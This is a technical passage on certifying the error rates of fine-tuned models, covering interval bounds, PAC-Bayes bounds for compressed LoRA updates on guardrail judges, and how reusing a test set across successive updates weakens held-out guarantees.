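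Part of the excess arises because IBP ignores how a network's internal values depend on one another, and this part grows with the size of the network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares IBP with the tightest possible ranges for networks without activation functions. At the start of training, IBP's relative precision falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. The analysis covers ranges of inputs, but ranges of parameters pass through the layers in the same way. A box for a deep network may therefore have to keep the early layers almost fixed, because small ranges there widen in every later layer.

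Tighter methods exist. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) obtained ranges much closer to the best possible by tracking how values depend on one another. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) adapts CROWN, which bounds a network's output by linear functions, to parameters that lie in ranges. Gowal and colleagues found that training can also make a network's IBP bounds tight.

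For a single linear layer on fixed embeddings, IBP is exact on each example, because each class has its own weights. But B̂(T) can be too high, because it takes the worst model for each example separately. Suppose one example is misclassified only if a weight is above 0.5, and another only if the same weight is below −0.5. If the box allows that weight to range from −1 to 1, IBP counts two possible errors, although no model makes both.

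An issuer can diagnose which problem it has by searching the box for the worst model it can find and testing that model on the same examples. If B̂(T) is 9% and the worst model found errs on 8% of them, at most one percentage point comes from loose bounds, and more data would help more than tighter bounds. If the worst model found errs on only 4%, tighter bounds may help more, although the search may have missed a worse model. The certificate still has to use B̂(T), not the error rate found by the search.

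Plain IBP probably cannot certify a box over all the parameters of a large language model. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation, on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It measures how strongly each known fact responds to training at the start of a LoRA run, and uses this to bound the probability that the model's preference for the right answer falls below a set level. A simplified version of the bound, which assumes that these responses stay constant, failed in 14 of 112 conditions. Even where such a bound holds, it covers one planned kind of training run, whereas a certified box covers any update that stays inside it.

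### When the issuer can list every input

Sampling error disappears if the issuer can check every relevant input. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this when applying LIDs to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The test worlds are small grids, including one where the program has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. A rule marks each action that could lead into a hole, and the method lists every position where such an action exists.

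For every parameter setting in the box, the program's most probable action must be safe in all of these positions. If at most M actions are safe in any position, it is enough that the total probability of the safe actions is always above M/(1 + M). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + M), and every unsafe action has a lower probability. If M is 3, the total must be above 75%.

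After ordinary training on a new lake, the program still chose safely in 88% of the risky positions on the old lake, but only 10% of its journeys across the old lake were free of unsafe moves. With EWC, the figures were 94% and 60%. With the box, both were 100%, and the program also reached the goal on the new lake in every run. The guarantee needs no β and no assumption about where the program starts. It does require a program that always takes its top-ranked action and a finite list of situations, which nobody could write for the messages users might send to a chatbot.

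### Several tasks, several failure probabilities

When a model has to preserve several old tasks, each task i gets its own box Tᵢ, and later models have to stay in the intersection of these boxes. For each parameter, the intersection's lower limit is the highest of the boxes' lower limits, and its upper limit is the lowest of their upper limits. If the ranges for one parameter are 0.9 to 1.1 and 1.0 to 1.3, the common range is 1.0 to 1.1. Every model in the intersection lies in T₁, so the certificate for the first task remains valid as the permitted region shrinks.

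The union bound adds the tasks' failure probabilities, so five certificates with β = 5% each could have up to a 25% chance of including a false one. Each 5% is valid only if the box was final before anyone used its certification sample. To keep the total at 5%, the issuer can give each task 1%. With 200 examples per task, Hoeffding's margin is then 10.7 percentage points, so Hoeffding's bound can't certify a 10% threshold even for a box with no possible errors. The exact binomial bound can still certify a box with up to 10 possible errors, compared with 12 for a single task at 5%.

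The sum has one term per certificate, and each certificate covers every update inside its box, so a thousand updates there use no more of the failure probability than one. But each new task shrinks the common region, and the model may eventually have too little room to learn. If the issuer then computes a new box around the current parameters, as the buffer version does, that box may contain models outside the old one. The new box therefore needs its own certificate for every old task, with fresh examples and a further share of the failure probability.

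## Certifying on the same data used for fine-tuning

A firm with only a few hundred labelled examples may need all of them for fine-tuning, which leaves none for a held-out test. It can still certify the fine-tuned model on the same examples if the update can be described in a few bits. Training could then have produced only a limited number of models, so one bound can cover them all.

### From a list of models to a code for updates

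Suppose the firm writes down a list of K models before it sees its 1,000 labelled messages. The union bound that covered 20 versions of the classifier works for this list too, with a margin of

√((ln K + ln(1/β))/(2N))

The firm can then pick a model from the list in any way, even by training on the 1,000 messages, as long as training always ends at a listed model.

Choosing from a short list adds little to the error limit. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares a fixed list of recipes for spending extra computing time on maths questions. With ln(K/β) = 4.4 and 659 questions, an error rate of about 3.9% gave an upper limit of 6.6%.

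An update stored in b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, so ln K is at most 0.69 × b. For 1,000 messages and β = 5%, the margin is 7.0 percentage points for a 10-bit update and 17.1 for an 80-bit one. A whole network of 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes 128 billion bits, which puts the margin far above 100%.

The firm doesn't have to treat all listed models equally. It can give each model h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of β × P(h). The total is still at most β, and the margin for h becomes

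√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/β))/(2N))

If the firm gives half the weight to the unmodified model and spreads the rest over 2⁸⁰ possible updates, the unmodified model's margin is only 4.3 points, while the margin for each of the others rises from 17.1 to 17.2. Statisticians call these weights a prior. The firm must fix them before it sees the sample, but they don't have to be correct, because a badly chosen prior gives a weaker limit that is still valid.

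A code for updates gives a natural prior. Suppose the firm writes each update as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin tosses begins with a given string of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and it can't begin with two of the strings. The weights 2^(−ℓ) therefore add up to at most 1 and can serve as the prior P(h). Each extra bit adds about 0.69 to ln(1/P(h)), so updates with shorter strings get smaller margins.

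### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea to a system that draws a model at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Q is the posterior, and it may depend on the sample. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence replaces ln(1/P(h)):

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h))

If Q always picks the same model, this is ln(1/P(h)) again. If all 2⁸⁰ updates have equal weight and Q is spread evenly over 1,024 of them, the divergence falls from 55.5 to 48.5, because the firm no longer has to specify which of the 1,024 it uses. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, give a standard form of the bound. With probability at least 1 − β, for every Q at once,

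R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/β))/(2(N − 1)))

where R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the population and empirical risks averaged over Q.

For neural networks, researchers often take P and Q to be normal distributions around the old parameters θ and the new parameters θ′. If both have the same standard deviation s in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between θ and θ′ divided by 2s². A larger s reduces the divergence, but Q then includes models further from θ′, which may be much worse. How much worse depends on how sharply the loss curves upwards around θ′, as measured by the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) combined the Hessian with distance from the pretrained weights. Counting bits, a more recent approach to fine-tuned models, applies directly to a single deployed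 model.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first useful bounds of this kind for language models by compressing what the models had learned. This required an extreme form of compression called SubLoRA, which *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) describes as training a small set of numbers that a fixed projection expands into a larger update. The bounds applied to how well a model predicts text, whereas a safety certificate needs a bound for a specific task.

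### Updates that fit in ten bytes

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies fine-tuned guardrail models, language models that check prompts and answers for harmful content. In the main case, φ is 1 if the guardrail model's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" differs from the human label. The certificate covers the outputs of one fixed chatbot or mixture of chatbots, so a new chatbot requires a new calculation.

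The length of the update depends on the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B can be a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At 16 bits each, those numbers still take up over 100,000 bits, and a model has many matrices like W₀.

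LoRA-XS uses the structure of W₀ to fix the directions of the change in advance, and trains only a tiny matrix that combines them. TinyLoRA reduces this matrix to as little as one number, which all the weight matrices in a layer can share. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so an update with one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. Each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to convert its rounded number back to a usable size, which adds 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues' own variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole model, which reduces the total from 576 to 80 bits.

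The frozen base model adds nothing to this length, however large it is, because the issuer fixed it before drawing the sample. The code only needs to contain enough information to rebuild the update from that base.

### The bound for 80 bits

Lamb and colleagues use a version of the PAC-Bayes bound that is tighter at low error rates. It is equivalent to

kl(R̂, R) ≤ (ℓ ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2N))/β))/N

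where ℓ is the length of the code and kl is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p:

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The certified limit is the largest R that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose an 80-bit update gets 10% of 792 examples wrong, and β = 5%. An 11-bit prefix encodes the update's length so that no code can be the beginning of another, so ℓ is 80 + 11 = 91. Then ℓ ln 2 is 63.1 and the other term is 6.7. Their sum divided by 792 is 0.088, and kl(10%, R) equals 0.088 at R = 26.9%. Hoeffding's form of the bound would give 30.4%.

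The table repeats the calculation for the four sample sizes in the study. For comparison, it also shows the limit from Hoeffding's inequality for N fresh examples with the same error rate, and how many fresh examples would be enough to match the first limit.

| N | Limit on the training data, 80 bits | Limit on N fresh examples | Fresh examples for the first limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 | 26.9% | 14.3% | 53 |
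| 1,344 | 22.3% | 13.3% | 99 |
| 28,984 | 12.2% | 10.7% | about 3,000 |
| 300,567 | 10.7% | 10.2% | about 33,000 |

The actual codes are a little longer because they also store a random seed, a one-bit flag for the compression method and up to five bits to record which settings the team selected. Choosing the best of a thousand settings after seeing the results would add only ten bits, which would raise the limit at N = 792 by one percentage point. The team can therefore use the whole sample for training, selection and certification.

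An unmodified base model needs no description. With 792 examples, Hoeffding's inequality would give it the same 26.9% limit if its error rate were about 22.5%. An 80-bit update therefore has to reduce the error rate from above 22.5% to 10% to improve the certificate, though a much smaller reduction may still improve the model.

### Five judges on four datasets

The team fine-tuned five guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. The datasets were OpenAI's moderation set, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and Egida, which contains attempts to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The ranges below cover the five models after rounding, with β = 5%.

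| Dataset | N | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

Ordinary LoRA had a vacuous certificate in every case. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and specification function. On BeaverTails, replacing LoRA with LoRA-GT lowered the certified error rate from 1.000 to between 0.169 and 0.226, but raised the test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

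Accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points on the two smallest datasets, nearly doubling several models' errors, although Lamb and colleagues describe the loss as generally slight. On Aegis, the error rate of the smaller Llama Guard rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the difference between LoRA and LoRA-GT was present before rounding, so that part comes from training so few parameters.

The second specification function was the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (0 or 1). It matters when an operator blocks answers above a chosen probability. For LoRA-GT on BeaverTails, the certified Brier scores were between 0.129 and 0.160. On Egida they were between 0.307 and 0.337, higher than the 0.25 a judge would score by always answering "50%". The Egida certificates are non-vacuous by the usual definition, but they don't show that the judge's probabilities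 are better than a constant 50%.

### Why 300,567 examples did not rescue LoRA

The bound depends on the length of the code divided by the number of examples, N, so more data can help considerably when the code is moderately short. One LoRA-XS update, for example, takes about 2,600 bits (1,800 nats), which is 2.3 nats per example on Egida and 0.006 on BeaverTails. The LoRA-XS certificates were accordingly 96% to 99.6% on Egida but only 21% to 24% on BeaverTails.

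Even after rounding and compression, LoRA updates for BeaverTails took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to encode. The shortest used 2.7 bits per example. With an error rate of 14.6%, the formula would give an upper limit of about 93% on the true error rate, far worse than guessing, and for the longer updates the limit reaches 100%. Certifying the shortest update at 20% would take about 57 million labelled examples.

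LoRA had the lowest test error for every model and dataset, so none of this means that it overfitted. The bound must hold for every update that a code of that length could describe, including updates that memorise the sample, even though training did not find those.

Lamb and colleagues found that ranking the methods by code length matched the ranking of their certificates in 39 of 40 cases. They concluded that the complexity of the update matters more for a tight certificate than the size of the base model. However, code length is an input to the bound, which explains much of this agreement. Code length is little help in predicting which judge will make the fewest errors, since the method with the longest codes made the fewest.

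### When stronger rounding stops paying

Rounding more coarsely shortens the code but can raise the judge's error rate. With one number for each of 32 layers, going from 4 bits to 2 bits per number shortens the code from 144 to 80 bits. At an error rate of 10%, this lowers the limit from 33.1% to 26.9% for N = 792, but only from 10.9% to 10.7% for N = 300,567. Using 2 bits therefore gives a lower limit on the small sample as long as rounding raises the error rate to no more than about 14.6%, while on the large sample an increase of 0.2 percentage points cancels the gain.

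In the experiments, LoRA-GT certificates were on average tighter with 2 bits than with 4 on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, but tighter with 4 bits on Aegis and BeaverTails.

The team's choice of scale also affected the error. At 2 bits, each number becomes −1, 0 or 1 times the scale. If the scale is large enough to represent the largest number without cutting it off, every number less than a third as large becomes zero. Searching for a smaller scale, which cuts off a few large numbers, reduced the average error added by 2-bit rounding over 60 updates from 12.5 to 6.5 points. At 4 bits, the average was 0.4 points.

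### Against a held-out test

Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes certificates with certificates computed on a held-out part of the training data. They varied the held-out share from 0.1% to 50% and used a bound with the same kl function but no code-length term. With very small held-out shares, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became the tighter of the two at a share of around 10% on those datasets and around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 points of each other.

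So the method has an advantage if the issuer can't spare about 80 of Egida's 792 examples. Even this may overstate the advantage, because the exact binomial bound is tighter than the kl bound for right-or-wrong scores. With 3 errors in 30 fresh examples, the kl bound gives a limit of 28.2% and the exact bound gives 23.9%, which is below the 26.9% for an 80-bit update with 10% errors on all 792 examples. A test of 30 examples could easily give a higher limit, though, since a judge with a true error rate of 10% makes more than 3 errors about 35% of the time.

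A held-out test also lets the issuer keep ordinary LoRA, which has a lower error rate. The team had separate test sets, with 196 examples for Egida and 33,396 for BeaverTails, and reported the LoRA version with the lowest test error. If β is divided among the nine candidate versions to account for that choice, Hoeffding's inequality gives the LoRA judges upper limits on error of 20% to 23% on Egida and about 15% on BeaverTails. On all four datasets, every LoRA judge's upper limit is below that of the best LoRA-GT certificate.

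Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound depends only on the measured error and the sample size, so it can't show which properties of an update help it generalise. That matters for research, but it matters little to an issuer who only needs a low, valid limit. A more practical advantage of the PAC-Bayes bound is that it covers all updates in the code at once, so the issuer can retrain the same base model on the same examples many times without dividing β again.

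The team also compared ways of choosing among LoRA-GT settings for the smaller Llama Guard. Choosing by certificate gave an average test error of 21.7% over the four datasets, and choosing on a held-out 10% gave 20.9%. On Egida, the setting chosen on held-out data had a lower test error (16.8% against 20.4%) but a higher certificate (56.8% against 39.4%), because its code was longer.

### The debate over small samples

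Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) asked in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* whether PAC-Bayes could give tighter bounds than a test set with only 30 to 60 examples. To give each method its best chance, they used 80,000 simulated tasks to train a separate learning algorithm for each bound. The tasks were simple, with one input number and two classes.

The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound, which is the kl bound for a test set. The exact binomial bound was tighter than both, and was tightest with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. At that split, however, the true error rate of the test-set method was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes method, which could learn from all the examples.

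Foong and colleagues also proved a limit on the usual way of deriving PAC-Bayes bounds. Even if the posterior equals the prior, so that nothing has been learned from the sample, a bound derived this way can at best match the Chernoff bound, not the tighter binomial bound. For 6 errors in 200, the Chernoff bound is 6.9% and the binomial bound is 5.8%. They left open whether a different proof could reach the binomial bound.

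In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) replied with experiments on four real datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples, removing up to 98% of the data. Their method trains the prior on one part of the data, trains the posterior on all of it and computes the bound on the part that the prior didn't use. They found that its certificates were competitive with test-set bounds and that using all the data helped most when little data remained.

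Their main comparison always reserved 10% of the data for testing, though they saw similar results with 20%. With 98% of the smallest dataset removed, 10% of the remainder is 7 or 8 examples, on which even a perfect score gives an error limit of about 34% at best. Foong and colleagues' test-set method did well because it used most of the data for testing. Which approach does better therefore depends partly on whether the issuer can choose the split.

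*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train-test split. According to the paper, on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 image classification, training the prior on part of the data amounts to an ordinary split with extra complexity. If nearly all the learning happens in the prior, the remaining examples are effectively a test set.

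Kim and colleagues average the parameters of several existing models with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, and learn only these weights from the new data. They centre the prior on equal weights. The method gave non-vacuous certificates with as few as 100 examples, including for the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B. Like LoRA-GT, it depends on a base that can already do most of the task.

### A base model that may have seen the sample

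The base model and the prior must not depend on the certification sample. If the base model's developers trained it on the labelled examples in that sample, the code contains only a small part of what the judge learned from them, and the bound is invalid.

Suppose a base model has memorised all 792 examples in a sample, and an 80-bit update leaves its answers unchanged. The empirical error is zero, and the formula gives an error limit of 8.4%, even if the judge gets 15% of new examples wrong. With 300,567 memorised examples, the limit would be 0.02%, so more data makes the false certificate look stronger. A held-out test fails in the same way if the base model was trained on the test examples.

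Lamb and colleagues point out that the base model can contain a great deal of information about the kind of data in the sample, as long as it doesn't depend on the sample itself. This is why tiny updates can be enough. They add that their datasets are standard evaluation sets for these models, and that they are "not aware of them forming part of the backbones' training data".

For Aegis and BeaverTails, the certification samples are the published training splits, so a guardrail model may already have been trained on them. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), for example, trained guardrail models on the Aegis 2.0 training split. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million training samples, some labelled by people and some synthetic, but doesn't name the sources of the human-labelled ones. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that lists the training data of many guardrails,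 gives "in-house data" for Qwen3Guard, and in-house data plus the public HH-RLHF dataset for Llama Guard 3. Outsiders can't tell from these descriptions whether the certification samples overlap with either model's training data.

A dataset can also influence a model's design without being used for training. The Qwen team tested its models on OpenAI Moderation, whose only split supplied the 1,344 certification examples. In one comparison, adding a "controversial" category raised the F1 score on that dataset, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 70.2 to 80.2. If the team kept the category partly because of that result, the base model depends slightly on the sample. Choosing between two designs transfers at most one bit of information about the sample, which an issuer could add to the code. Nobody can make this correction for an unknown number of earlier choices, or for direct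 training on the examples.

An issuer can avoid the problem by collecting and labelling its own examples after the developer has released the base model's parameters, because the base model can't have been trained on them. The smallest experiment used 792 examples, which is few enough for one organisation to label.

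## Reusing one test set for successive updates

A firm that retrains its abusive-message classifier every week will want to test each version on the same 1,000 messages, because labelling new ones costs money. The usual held-out bound covers the first version but may not cover the second, because the developer has seen the first result and acted on it.

This can happen without anyone cheating. If version 3 scores better than version 2, the developer will naturally continue from version 3, keeping both any real improvement and any luck with these particular messages.

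### Useless updates that raise the score

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of messages wrong. Each update corrects a random twentieth of these errors, or 0.5% of all messages, and introduces equally many new ones, so the population risk stays at 10% whichever updates the developer keeps. On the 1,000 test messages, an update changes about ten results, and the corrections sometimes outnumber the new errors by chance. The developer keeps an update only if it lowers the number of test errors.

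If the classifier starts with 100 errors on the test, the first update removes 1.2 errors on average, counting a discarded update as zero. Later gains are smaller because fewer errors remain. The measured error rate falls to about 9% after 10 updates and about 5% after 100. Adding Hoeffding's margin for a single test, 3.9 percentage points, the firm would then certify an error limit of 8.9% for a classifier that still gets 10% of messages wrong. The developer only needed to know whether each update did better than the last one kept, without seeing any test messages or scores.

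### Counting the updates that could have followed

A union bound can still cover this situation if the developer learns only whether each update passed or failed. The first update is a single model. The second can be one of two models, depending on whether the first passed. The third can be one of four, and so on. Over T updates, the number of models that could ever reach the test is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1

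The models that could be tested over T rounds form a branching tree, and the developer follows one path through it. The whole tree is fixed before the sample is drawn, even if nobody writes it down, as long as the developer's choices depend on the test set only through the pass or fail results. Giving each model a failure probability of β/(2ᵀ − 1) then keeps the chance of any false approval at or below β.

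For T = 10, the tree contains 1,023 models. With N = 1,000 and β = 5%, Hoeffding's margin rises from 3.9 points for one test to

√(ln(1,023/0.05)/(2 × 1,000)) = 7.0 points

The table compares this, in percentage points, with two alternatives. In one, the developer fixes all T updates before the first test. In the other, the developer divides the 1,000 messages into T separate test sets and uses each once, with a failure probability of β/T per test.

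| Updates T | All fixed in advance | Chosen after each pass or fail | Separate test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 61.6 |

Reuse with the tree correction is much better than splitting the messages, but it still makes the test hard to pass. With the exact binomial bound and a 5% limit, each classifier in a series of ten can make at most 24 errors in 1,000, instead of 38 for a single test. A classifier with a true error rate of 3% would then pass about 15% of the time, instead of 94%.

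*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general rule, of which the tree count is an instance. If everything the developer has learned from the sample fits into k bits, the failure probability grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A list of the messages the last version got wrong contains far more than one bit, so a firm that gives its developers such a list can't use the tree count.

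### Exact scores, rounding and noise

Publishing the exact score also increases the number of possible models. An error count on 1,000 messages can take 1,001 values, so each point in the tree has 1,001 branches instead of two. By the tenth update there are about 10²⁷ possible models, and the margin is 18.1 points. If the firm rounds each published score to the nearest five points, there are only 21 possible values and the margin is 12.3 points. For graded scores with many decimal places, there can be so many branches that the bound is vacuous.

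Exact scores are useful to an attacker too. In many competitions, entrants can see the test inputs but not the labels. An entrant can learn a label by changing one answer and seeing whether the score moves up or down by 0.1 points. Dwork and colleagues simulated a less deliberate version with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. The simulated analyst looked for input variables that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out examples that had helped to select the variables.

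*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if it beats the previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A submitter then learns nothing by changing one answer, because the effect on the score is smaller than the step. With a step of five points, the score can improve only about 20 times, so the number of possible histories grows much more slowly than 2ᵀ.

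In their worst-case analysis, the error of a leaderboard with exact scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions k, while the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to

(ln(kN)/N)^(1/3)

With N = 1,000, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by 1.12. But the second is already 0.23 at 100 submissions, before any constants, so the guarantee is of little use for a test set this small. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

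Adding noise limits how much a published result can depend on any single example. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the developer learns only that the held-out average is close to it. If they differ, it returns the held-out average plus random noise. It also adds noise to the comparison. In the simulation with random labels, this prevented the false 63%, although the simulation used settings less strict than the proof requires.

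The proven bounds for such methods are often too weak to use. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) shows that even its improved bounds beat using separate test data for each question only when both the dataset and the number of questions are large. The paper's alternative, Guess and Check, takes an estimate and error margin from any method and checks them on held-out data. A successful check reveals very little about that data, so the guarantee weakens mainly when checks fail. In one run with 30,000 examples, only 4 of 40,000 checks failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within a factor of two of the actual error.

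### Recycling unused failure probability

Dividing β equally over the tree is wasteful. For 15 updates and β = 5%, each test gets 0.00015%, and most of the 5% goes to models that nobody will ever build. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) develops better ways to divide β, keeping the rule that developers learn only whether an update passed.

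The issuer can improve on this by reusing the allowance of every approved update. If the update was good, its test can no longer produce a false approval, so its share is free for later tests. If it was bad, a false approval has already happened, and β limits only the chance of at least one, so further ones don't count against it. The issuer chooses in advance how to pass the shares on. Suppose it gives the first test 80% of the 5%, or 4%, and, for as long as updates keep failing, gives each next test 80% of what remains. If the first update passes, the second test gets 80% of the first test's 4%, or 3.2%. If the first update fails, the second test gets only 0.8%, so this plan suits a developer who expects most updates to pass.

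Feng and colleagues also use the similarity between successive models. If a bad version fails and the next version gives exactly the same answers, the next version must fail too, so testing it adds no risk of a false approval. If the two are only similar, the second test adds some risk, but less than a union bound allows for, so the issuer can use a more lenient cut-off. But the issuer sees only one path through the tree and can't measure how similar the other models would have been. One of their methods therefore uses only the similarity between versions in the same run of failures. In another, the developer specifies a series of hypothetical updates before testing begins. The issuer computes how closely the real updates resemble the hypothetical ones, but never releases the hypothetical updates or reveals their results.

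In the first simulation, the starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 examples and continued in the direction of changes that had passed. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When each test had a 10% chance of approving a bad update, with no correction for repeated testing, at least one bad update passed in 75% of the runs. The uncorrected procedure reported that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. The corrected methods kept the chance of any false approval to the intended 10%.

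In the second simulation, most updates were real improvements, because the developer kept refitting the model on new data. The test set had 800 examples and allowed 15 tests.

| Method | Updates approved, on average |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling, similarity within a run of failures | 5 |
| Recycling, similarity to hypothetical updates | 5.5 |

By the end, the approved model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the last method and 0.75 with Bonferroni. The ranking was the same in a test on intensive care records, where models predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, but the differences were smaller. The calculations use a normal approximation for AUC, so the guarantee is approximate for small test sets, although it held in the simulation with 100 examples.

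### ease.ml/ci

Software teams use continuous integration to test every code change automatically. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) presents a version for machine learning that also manages the test set.

The user writes a condition about up to three quantities: the new model's accuracy n, the old model's accuracy o, and the share d of predictions on which they differ. Each condition includes a tolerance. For example,

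n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01

requires the new model to be two points more accurate, with the difference estimated to within one point. Results between one and three points are then inconclusive. The user decides beforehand whether they count as a pass or a fail, and a certificate needs the stricter choice. The user also states the failure probability, the number of updates the test set must last for, and whether developers will see the results.

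From these settings, the system calculates how many labelled examples it needs. Take the condition n > 0.8 ± 0.05, which corresponds to an error rate below 20%, with 32 updates, visible results and β = 0.01%. The tree count gives

N = (32 ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2 × 0.05²) = (22.2 + 9.2)/0.005 ≈ 6,279

With a tolerance of one percentage point instead of five, the requirement is 156,955 labels. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels per 32 updates reasonable for many users, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label.

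After the 32nd update, an alarm goes off to signal that the test set is used up. The developers can then use it as ordinary development data, and the user has to supply a new one. Users can also choose to replace the test set as soon as any update passes. All earlier results on the current set are then failures, so there is only one possible sequence of results and 32 possible models instead of 2³² − 1. For the condition above, this reduces the number of labels required to 2,536. This option suits conditions that few updates will pass.

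Comparing similar models reduces the number of test examples needed the most. If the old and new versions differ on at most 10% of inputs, the difference in their accuracy has a small variance, so the system can use Bennett's inequality instead of Hoeffding's. For 32 updates with visible results and a one-point tolerance, this lowers the requirement from about 642,000 examples to 67,000. Only examples on which the two versions disagree need labels, because the others can't affect the difference. Renggli and colleagues report 2,188 labels per update, but their formula leaves out the correction for 32 reuses. With the correction, the figure is a tenth of 67,000, or about 6,700.

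One test of the system used eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. Even with the results hidden, Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 examples for a tolerance of two percentage points. The system needed fewer examples because the models were similar, so the competition's 5,509 were enough. With the results visible, the same examples supported a tolerance of 2.2 points.

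### How far reuse has misled in practice

Worst-case bounds assume that the developer makes the most harmful use of every test result, which most developers don't do. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two large checks for overfitting in practice. When researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones. A study of more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle found little evidence of serious overfitting.

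There are exceptions. One team in a Kaggle competition to detect the Higgs boson led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the hidden data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve the public score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Even if all the entrants had chosen their systems before seeing any scores, Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 systems and 100 tasks would be 24.7 percentage points.

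Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect directly with 36,000 trained models in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). For each of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, they repeatedly tried 30 random training settings and compared choosing the best on the test set with choosing it on separate data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 points on average. It hardly changed the rankings, with one pair of neighbouring models swapping places on two of the five benchmarks.

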